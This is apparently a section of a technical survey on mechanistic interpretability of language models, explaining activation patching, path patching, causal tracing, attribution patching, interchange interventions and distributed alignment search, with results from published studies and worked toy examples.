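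This distinction is related to an older one in statistics, where causal mediation analysis separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may affect patients directly but also give them headaches, leading them to take aspirin, which may have its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models, treating the model's components as the intermediate variables. They studied gender bias with prompts like "The nurse said that", measuring the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". This ratio was 3.1%/22.4% = 0.14 for "nurse" and 31.5%/2.4% = 13.1 for "man", and the total effect is the change between the two. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave a component its value from the "man" prompt. To measure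 the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value.

Direct and indirect effects are both measured by patching, but in opposite directions. If they add up to the total effect, a component has the same effect whichever run the researcher patches. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects approximately added up to the total for gender bias, which surprised them because the model is non-linear. They don't add up for the AND and OR gates. The total effect is 1 for both gates, but A's direct and indirect effects sum to 0 for the AND gate and 2 for the OR gate.

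### What a prompt pair tests

Patching finds only components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can reveal components that respond to which landmark the prompt names. Replacing it with an Italian translation can reveal those that respond to the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" can reveal those that respond to which fact the prompt asks for. None of these pairs would reveal a component that responds in the same way to any landmark, because both prompts in each pair mention one.

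If a pair of prompts differs in two ways, patching cannot show which difference the model responded to. For example, "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinets" differ in the number of both nouns. If patching the last token's activation switches the verb from "is" to "are", that activation may carry the number of the subject, or only the number of the nearest noun. Changing "key" to "keys" while keeping "cabinets" the same isolates the subject. Even then, the activation might carry the particular word "keys" rather than the subject's number. Copying the activation from "The dogs near the cabinets" would test this, because the only relevant thing "dogs" shares with "keys" is its number.

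*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used near-synonyms to look for rhyme planning in six Qwen3 models. One prompt has a line ending "laughed in bliss", and the other replaces "bliss" with "joy", which changes the rhyme but hardly changes the meaning. After layer 1 activations were copied from the "joy" prompt into the "bliss" prompt, the model continued "until they all became a toy". By itself this is weak evidence of planning, since patching a changed word in such an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. Comparing positions is more informative. Patching the last word of the line changed the rhyme in the models with at least 4 billion parameters, but patching the line break had no detectable effect at any size, so there was no sign that the models stored a planned rhyme there.

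### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to work out a whole route in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This is an easier test than producing the right name outright, which GPT-2 small did 79.7% of the time in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

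A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Ordinary patching gives a rough outline of how the model does it. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), changed the second "John" to "Mary" and restored the residual stream one layer and position at a time. The deciding information was at the second name up to about layer 7 and at the last token after layer 8. But as Nanda points out, this shows where the information is, not what the model does with it. The model might detect the repetition at the second name and pass on the result, or it might pass on the name itself and compare it with the others later.

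Ordinary patching also changes everything downstream of a component, so it can't show whether attention head A affects head B directly. Path patching tests for this direct effect. Researchers first run both prompts and save all activations. They then rerun the original prompt with A's value from the other prompt and all other attention heads held at their original values, and record the input B would receive. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only B's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, none of which repeats.

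They worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Last token | Pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
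| Name-mover heads | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |

Changing the direct path from the three name movers to the output caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names, Wang and colleagues applied their weights to other names, and the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four S-inhibition heads fed into the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. Patching those paths moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

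The name movers could avoid the name "John" or the position where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues built prompts that separate these two signals. For example, putting John before Mary in the first clause changes the position of the repeated name but not the name itself. They copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of prompt into the original sentence. The table shows the resulting logit difference, where a positive number favours "Mary".

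| Repeated name in the other prompt | First appears in the same position | First appears in the other position |
|---|---|---|
| The same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone made the model prefer "John", but changing the name alone did not. GPT-2 small therefore relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared. The obvious corrupted prompt, which replaces the second "John" with "Mary", changes both signals and so would not have shown which one matters more.

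The account also predicts that if the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the share of cases in which it did so from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the remaining heads still produced 87% of the logit difference. But disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

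### Noise, swapped prompts and the choice of metric

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted prompts with random noise instead of swapping names, in a method they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts, such as one asking for the city of the Space Needle, and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject.

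When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with swapped subjects, the peak in the middle layers almost disappeared. It was two to five times as high with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways that no real prompt would, and found evidence of this in the indirect-object circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

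This is a good reason to prefer swapped prompts, although it doesn't show that the original peak was an artifact. Noise removes almost all information about the subject, while replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps the information that the subject is a famous European landmark. Part of the difference in results may come from components that handle this shared information.

The metric affects the result too. Probability depends very non-linearly on the logit difference. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right one from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 7 adds less than one percentage point. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of "Mary". In the corrupted run, the probability of "Mary" already averaged only 0.03,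 so restoring one of these heads could hardly reduce it further. Zhang and Nanda found both heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

Logit difference can also be misleading, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The corrupted model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two answers' scores closer together, which looks like partial recovery. Checking each answer's score separately would reveal this.

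### Tracing and editing facts

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. They successfully edited a layer in the range where tracing had found the largest effects.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects predict where edits work. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, measured each fact's tracing effect in several layers, then edited the fact in each of those layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of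 the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% everywhere except the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this ceiling can't fully explain these figures. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these methods and goals, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

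Their explanation is that a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing would then correctly show which activations carry a fact during a run, but not which weights are best to change. This seems right, and it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model ordinarily stores a fact, a limitation that steering shares.

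### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Let $a$ be an activation in the run under study, $a + \delta$ its value in the other run, and $M$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The exact effect and its estimate are

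$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small contributions, such as a single head's output, but poor for the whole residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), applied the same approximation to the connections between components and outperformed existing automatic methods at finding circuits.

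Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the estimate misses important components. In saturation, a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, so a small change makes no difference and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch would redirect the head. In cancellation, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero. They recalculated the attention weights exactly to deal with saturation, and blocked the gradient through one layer at a time to deal with cancellation. They also recommend using the estimates only to decide which sites to patch first. Exact patching then removes false positives with little compute, but a component with a wrongly low estimate may never be patched.

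Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derived the leading part of the error from a Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Calculating the correction term from $H$ takes one additional backward pass per component. Adding this term to $\hat{\Delta}$ gives a corrected estimate. Dividing the term's size by that of $\hat{\Delta}$ gives a reliability score, where a high value suggests that $\hat{\Delta}$ is unreliable. If the patch is large, one can also apply the correction in several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient and $H$ at each.

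As an invented example, let $M(a) = 10\,\sigma(a)$, with $a = 6$ in one run and $a = 0$ in the other. Replacing the 6 with the 0 changes $M$ by −4.98. Attribution patching estimates only −0.15 because the curve is nearly flat at 6. Adding the second-order term only brings the estimate to −0.59, but the reliability score is about 3, a clear sign that the approximation is poor. Five corrected steps give −4.88.

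Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching (%) | One correction (%) | Five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
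| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

One head of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its rank to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps barely helped, so exact patching is still the only dependable way to identify which heads matter there.

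## Testing a hypothesised algorithm with interchange interventions

Activation patching can show that a site affects the output. To test a reasoning route, researchers also need to know what the output should be after each patch if the model follows that route. They can work this out by writing the route as an algorithm and making the corresponding patch in the algorithm.

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as INFER with its variable *lexrel*.
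2. Assign each variable to a site in the model.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable its value from the source. Run the model on the base, but give the site its activation from the source.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The swap in step 3 is an interchange intervention.

### A swap that separates the relation from the label

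In one pair of MoNLI examples, the base has the premise "not holding plants" and the hypothesis "not holding flowers", and the source has the premise "holding flowers" and the hypothesis "holding plants". Both have the label "entailment".

| | Base | Source | Base with the source's *lexrel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | broader to narrower | narrower to broader | narrower to broader |
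| Contains "not" | yes | no | yes |
| Label under INFER | entailment | entailment | neutral |

The answer should therefore become "neutral" if the site stores the lexical relation, and stay "entailment" if it stores the final label.

The two hypotheses predict the same outputs in an ordinary run, because the relation, the "not" and the label all come from the same sentence pair and so always fit together. The swap combines the relation from one example with the "not" from another, and the hypotheses then predict different answers.

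One changed answer is weak evidence, because a swap that merely disrupts the model might also produce "neutral". A second source, from "holding plants" to "holding flowers", helps to rule this out because it has the same relation as the base but the label "neutral". If the site stores the relation, the answer should stay "entailment", and if it stores the label, the answer should change to "neutral".

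Even together, the two swaps can't rule out every alternative to INFER. Suppose the site stores the two nouns, and later layers look up the label for that pair combined with the "not" in the base. After the first swap, the model would look up "flowers" and "plants" with "not" and answer "neutral", as INFER predicts. To detect this route, researchers would have to swap one noun at a time.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

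Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[M_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base–source pairs, $M_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ is the model's output on base $b$ when the activation at site $L$ is replaced by the one from source $s$, and $A_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap of variable $X$. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out.

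An IIA score means little without knowing which pairs went into it. Suppose a model labels every MoNLI example correctly, and the two relations are equally common with and without "not". The expected IIA for *lexrel* then depends on what later layers take from the site:

| What later layers take from the site | All pairs (%) | Only pairs without "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | 100 | 100 |
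| Both nouns | 100 | 100 |
| The final label | 50 | 100 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |

A site the model ignores scores 50%, because half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Without negated sentences, a site that stores the label gets a perfect score.

If the outputs match for every possible intervention on the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model. Intervening on the model and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The algorithm can be much simpler than the model. The outputs rarely match for every intervention, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how often they do.

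### INFER inside BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested INFER on the BERT model they had trained on negated MoNLI examples. They considered 36 sites, one in each of the 12 layers for each of three tokens, namely the two nouns and the classification token. The classification token is a marker at the start of the input, and BERT computes its label from this token's final activation.

Probes decoded the relation *lexrel* with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 sites, and the final label at 32. The exceptions were all in the early layers of the classification token. In its third and fourth layers, probes could decode the relation well but not the label, which is consistent with BERT computing the relation first. But these results could not show which of the 34 sites BERT used, if any.

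Running every swap at every site would have taken too long, so the researchers tried a random sample at each site and chose the most promising site, the hypothesis noun in layer 3. There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples. They then linked two examples if swaps in both directions gave the answers INFER predicts, and searched for groups in which every example was linked to every other.

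The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 of the 2,678 examples, or about 9% of the dataset in total. The group of 98 used only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns in MoNLI, so it covers a particular range of meanings rather than a random sample of them.

If each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$, so these groups are far too large to be accidents. But they could have an explanation other than INFER. The researchers required each group to include both lexical relations, so that some swaps had to change the answer, though they did not require both plain and negated sentences. In a group with only one kind of sentence, a site that stores the final label would also pass.

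BERT might follow INFER on more examples than this search could find. As Geiger, Richardson and Potts note, BERT might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, or in only part of an activation, and their greedy search might have missed larger groups. They concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm, which the evidence supports for a small part of MoNLI.

### Comparing probes and swaps at the same sites

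In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues compare probing with interchange interventions directly. They begin with a small artificial network that adds three numbers. One unit computes $x + y$, another computes $x + y + z$ and a third copies $z$, but the output depends only on the second. A probe can read $x + y$ perfectly from the first unit. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third would output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the source's intermediate sum replaced the base's. Making the same replacement in the first unit leaves the network's answer at 6, so the network does not use that unit as the algorithm requires.

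The main experiment used MQNLI, an inference dataset with sentences like "every baker eats no bread". Its labels come from an algorithm that compares matching words in the premise and hypothesis, then combines the results phrase by phrase. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, while an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, got 46.3%.

For each of 13 variables in the algorithm, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, ran swaps between all of them at dozens of sites, and looked for the largest group in which every swap matched the algorithm. The table gives that group's size for five variables.

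| Relation between the premise's and the hypothesis's… | BERT (% of examples) | LSTM (% of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Subject quantifiers ("every", "no") | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Verb phrases | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

For the relation between object noun phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every site, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy made little difference. Swaps had the effects the algorithm predicts at only a few sites. The best of these was the adjective before the object in the premise, in layer 4. The probe results alone gave no reason to choose this site over the others.

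Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested 22 similar hypotheses, in which the variable combined slightly fewer or slightly more words than those in the object noun phrases. None did better than the original, but one that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples short of it. The swaps are therefore evidence for the original variable over most of the alternatives, but they hardly distinguish it from the one with the added noun.

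### Learning where a variable is

These experiments swapped whole activations, which may contain several variables. Swapping individual numbers within an activation doesn't solve the problem, because a variable can be spread over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

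$$h_1 = p\cos 20° - q\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20° + q\cos 20°$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Swapping in the source's value of p should make the answer true. But swapping in the source's $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are p and q again. Swapping in the source's first coordinate and rotating forward gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

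Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation. It takes the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ from the base and the source, rotates both, swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^\top\big(D_k R h_s + (I - D_k) R h_b\big)$$

The matrix $R$ is the rotation, and $D_k$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives a shorter form, which is equivalent to

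$$h' = h_b + V^\top V (h_s - h_b)$$

where the rows of $V$ are the $k$ directions to swap. The base activation changes only within this subspace.

To train $R$, the researcher makes a swap, lets the model finish its run, and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the language model's weights, to reduce the cross-entropy between the two. DAS is thus trained to find directions that change the output as the algorithm predicts, whereas a probe is trained to find directions that predict the variable. The researcher still has to choose the layer and token position and, in standard DAS, search by hand for a good value of $k$, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes.

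Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to another BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly. In layer 9 of the classification token, they found one 256-dimensional subspace for the lexical relation and another for the presence of "not", with an IIA of 100%. Without a rotation, the best result for any layer or variable they tried was 64%. The DAS result looks much stronger than the 2020 result, which found groups of at most 98 examples, but the model, site and measure all differ.

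They then tested whether the subspace for the relation held a relation at all. Within it, they trained a second rotation to find a smaller subspace for the identity of one of the nouns. Swapping this smaller subspace gave the answers expected from replacing that noun, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. They concluded that the larger subspace held a "data structure" containing two separate word identities. On this reading, BERT had not yet combined the nouns into a relation at that site, although it might do so in a later layer. The perfect IIA for *lexrel* was compatible with the subspace holding either a relation or two separate identities.

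The second test may be less decisive than it appears from its score. If a word like "animal" is nearly always the broader one in its pair, swapping the relation should give mostly the same answers as swapping the noun. A better test would use words that are broader in some pairs and narrower in others, such as "dog", which is broader than "pug" but narrower than "animal".

The same check gave the opposite result in a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. DAS found subspaces for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" with an IIA of up to 100%. It could not find the identity of the first object within the left pair's subspace, where IIA was 50 to 51%, about chance. This network does seem to compute an abstract relation and discard the identities of the objects.

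### Held-out pairs

All these DAS scores are for the pairs used to train the rotation. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional activation involves 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters, so DAS can fit chance patterns in its training pairs, much as a large probe can memorise labels. A convincing test needs new pairs, preferably with words that did not appear in training. Even a high score on new pairs is not conclusive, because a flexible enough search can find subspaces that change the output in ways the model doesn't ordinarily use.

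Held-out tests have produced some very low scores. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace, to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. It used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 to choose among three training runs, and 64 for testing. In two checkpoints of a language model, swapping the learned subspace produced the exact answer expected from the new carry in one and eight of the test pairs (1.6% and 12.5%). Scores on the 256 tuning pairs were below 10%, so the search had failed before the final test. The models might represent the carry elsewhere, in a form that this method cannot isolate, or not at all.

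### Larger models and the MIB benchmark

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS and applied it to Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Researchers have since tested a wider range of algorithms. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year.

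*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on the same variables, with fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. One of its tasks is answering multiple-choice questions. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the base input has options labelled A to D with D correct, and the source input has options labelled P to S with Q correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce B, the base's second letter, while replacing the base's answer letter with the source's should produce Q.

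Another task tests for a carry in two-digit addition. With "17 + 25" as the base and "30 + 47" as the source, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third, called RAVEL, tests whether a city's continent, country and language can be changed separately. The table shows each method's IIA in its best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | DAS (%) | Selected neurons (%) | Selected autoencoder features (%) | Whole activation (%) |
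|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer letter | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| City's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS did best overall. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, since DAS is the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its directions, while the others only select from existing directions. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation.

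The multiple-choice results support the two-step algorithm because the position and the letter respond separately to swaps. The evidence for a carry variable is weak in Llama and absent in Gemma-2 2B, where DAS reached only 35%, about chance, in its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

The country score is also weaker than it looks, because a subspace with no effect would score about 50%. In half of the RAVEL swaps, the question is about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same.

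Entrants to the later competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* tested two versions of DAS with added non-linear functions. Averaged over layers, both raised IIA for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the simpler version scored 53% and standard DAS 54%, while the more flexible version has no reported score. The organisers warn that more flexible methods can find variables that the model does not have, so these gains need further checks.

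### Algorithms that hold for some inputs

An intermediate IIA can mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several hypotheses about the algorithm GPT-2 small uses for a task with three inputs. Only a trivial algorithm, which combines all three inputs in a single step, had a perfect score at every layer. The more informative algorithms were each only partly accurate, so the paper proposes combining them and choosing which one applies based on the input.

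Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, returned to the approach of the 2020 MoNLI study and searched for groups of inputs that can be swapped with one another. One experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of input pairs behaved as predicted in both directions. The hypothesis held well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, but poorly when it was one of the six in between. When the researchers sorted new inputs by this rule, IIA within the groups was 90%.

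In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace trained to isolate a city's language had a held-out interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 14.3%, but IIA was about 98% for swaps among English-speaking cities and for swaps among Spanish-speaking cities. The subspace distinguished a few large language groups but did not carry language in general. Swapping between cities with the same language should leave the answer unchanged, so the high scores within each group are weak evidence that the model uses this subspace.

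These methods normally require a researcher to specify the whole algorithm before studying the model, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) identifies as a major restriction. Li and colleagues show how to partly avoid this restriction, using a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple comparisons between input symbols. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" always gives the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the model's ordinary outputs which formula it computes.

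They began with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer, and found a site in layer 7 where its IIA was about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "a and b" was true. When "a and b" is false, the answer equals c, so on those inputs a site that stores only c can't be distinguished from one that stores the answer. This split suggested that "a and b" was a missing variable, and DAS found a site for it with near-perfect IIA.

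Swapping this variable can distinguish the two formulas. Suppose a, b and c are all false in the base input. Setting "a and b" to true makes the first formula true, but setting "a or c" to true leaves the second false, because "b or c" is still false. Li and colleagues concluded that their model uses the first formula. They have applied this step-by-step search only to the logic task, and most of their other tests involve a single variable.

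## Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions in activation space along which swapping in values from another input changes a model's answer as an algorithm predicts. Those directions may carry the algorithm's variable in ordinary runs. But the swap may instead put the model into an unusual state, in which a normally inactive part of it produces the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, is the same in both cases.

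### A path that opens only during the swap

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The second has a large weight but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

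Patching the third unit with its value from another input $x'$ changes the output to $x'$, as it should. But so does patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit alone:

$$h' = h + \big((h_s - h) \cdot v\big)\, v = \left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right), \qquad y' = 2 \cdot \tfrac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

Here $h_s$ is the activation on the source input $x'$. If $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and affects the output through the second. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

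The MLP blocks of a transformer have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block multiplies 3,072 hidden values by a matrix that reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. These form the matrix's null space, and the directions at right angles to them form its row space. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch relied on the disconnected null-space part.

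Makelov and colleagues applied this test to the indirect-object task. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the S-inhibition heads send the repeated name's position to the name movers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to play no significant part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this block's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that, on average, GPT-2 no longer scores the right name above the wrong one.

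| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP's hidden values | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual-stream activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, but patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed its null-space part. The residual-stream direction, found with DAS, passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream connects to something downstream, so for the second check the researchers defined the row space as the directions that the three name mover heads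 read. The residual-stream direction was also close to the one that most affects these heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the heads that produce the position signal write to it.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction that changed the model's answers, with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch inside an MLP is poor evidence that the MLP is part of the model's reasoning route. Some of the MLP's hidden directions vary with the position signal because its input contains that signal. Other hidden directions can affect the name movers simply because the MLP can write to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and they recommend searching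 the residual stream instead.

The researchers got a similar result for factual recall when they used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks. Patching along these directions made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, but the effect vanished when they removed the null-space part or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME, which edits a fact by changing one layer's weights, does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction. That intervention also stopped working without its null-space part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact.

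### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these cases an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a direction both sides consider genuine can also fail the row-space test. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). The row space is spanned by (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector to patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

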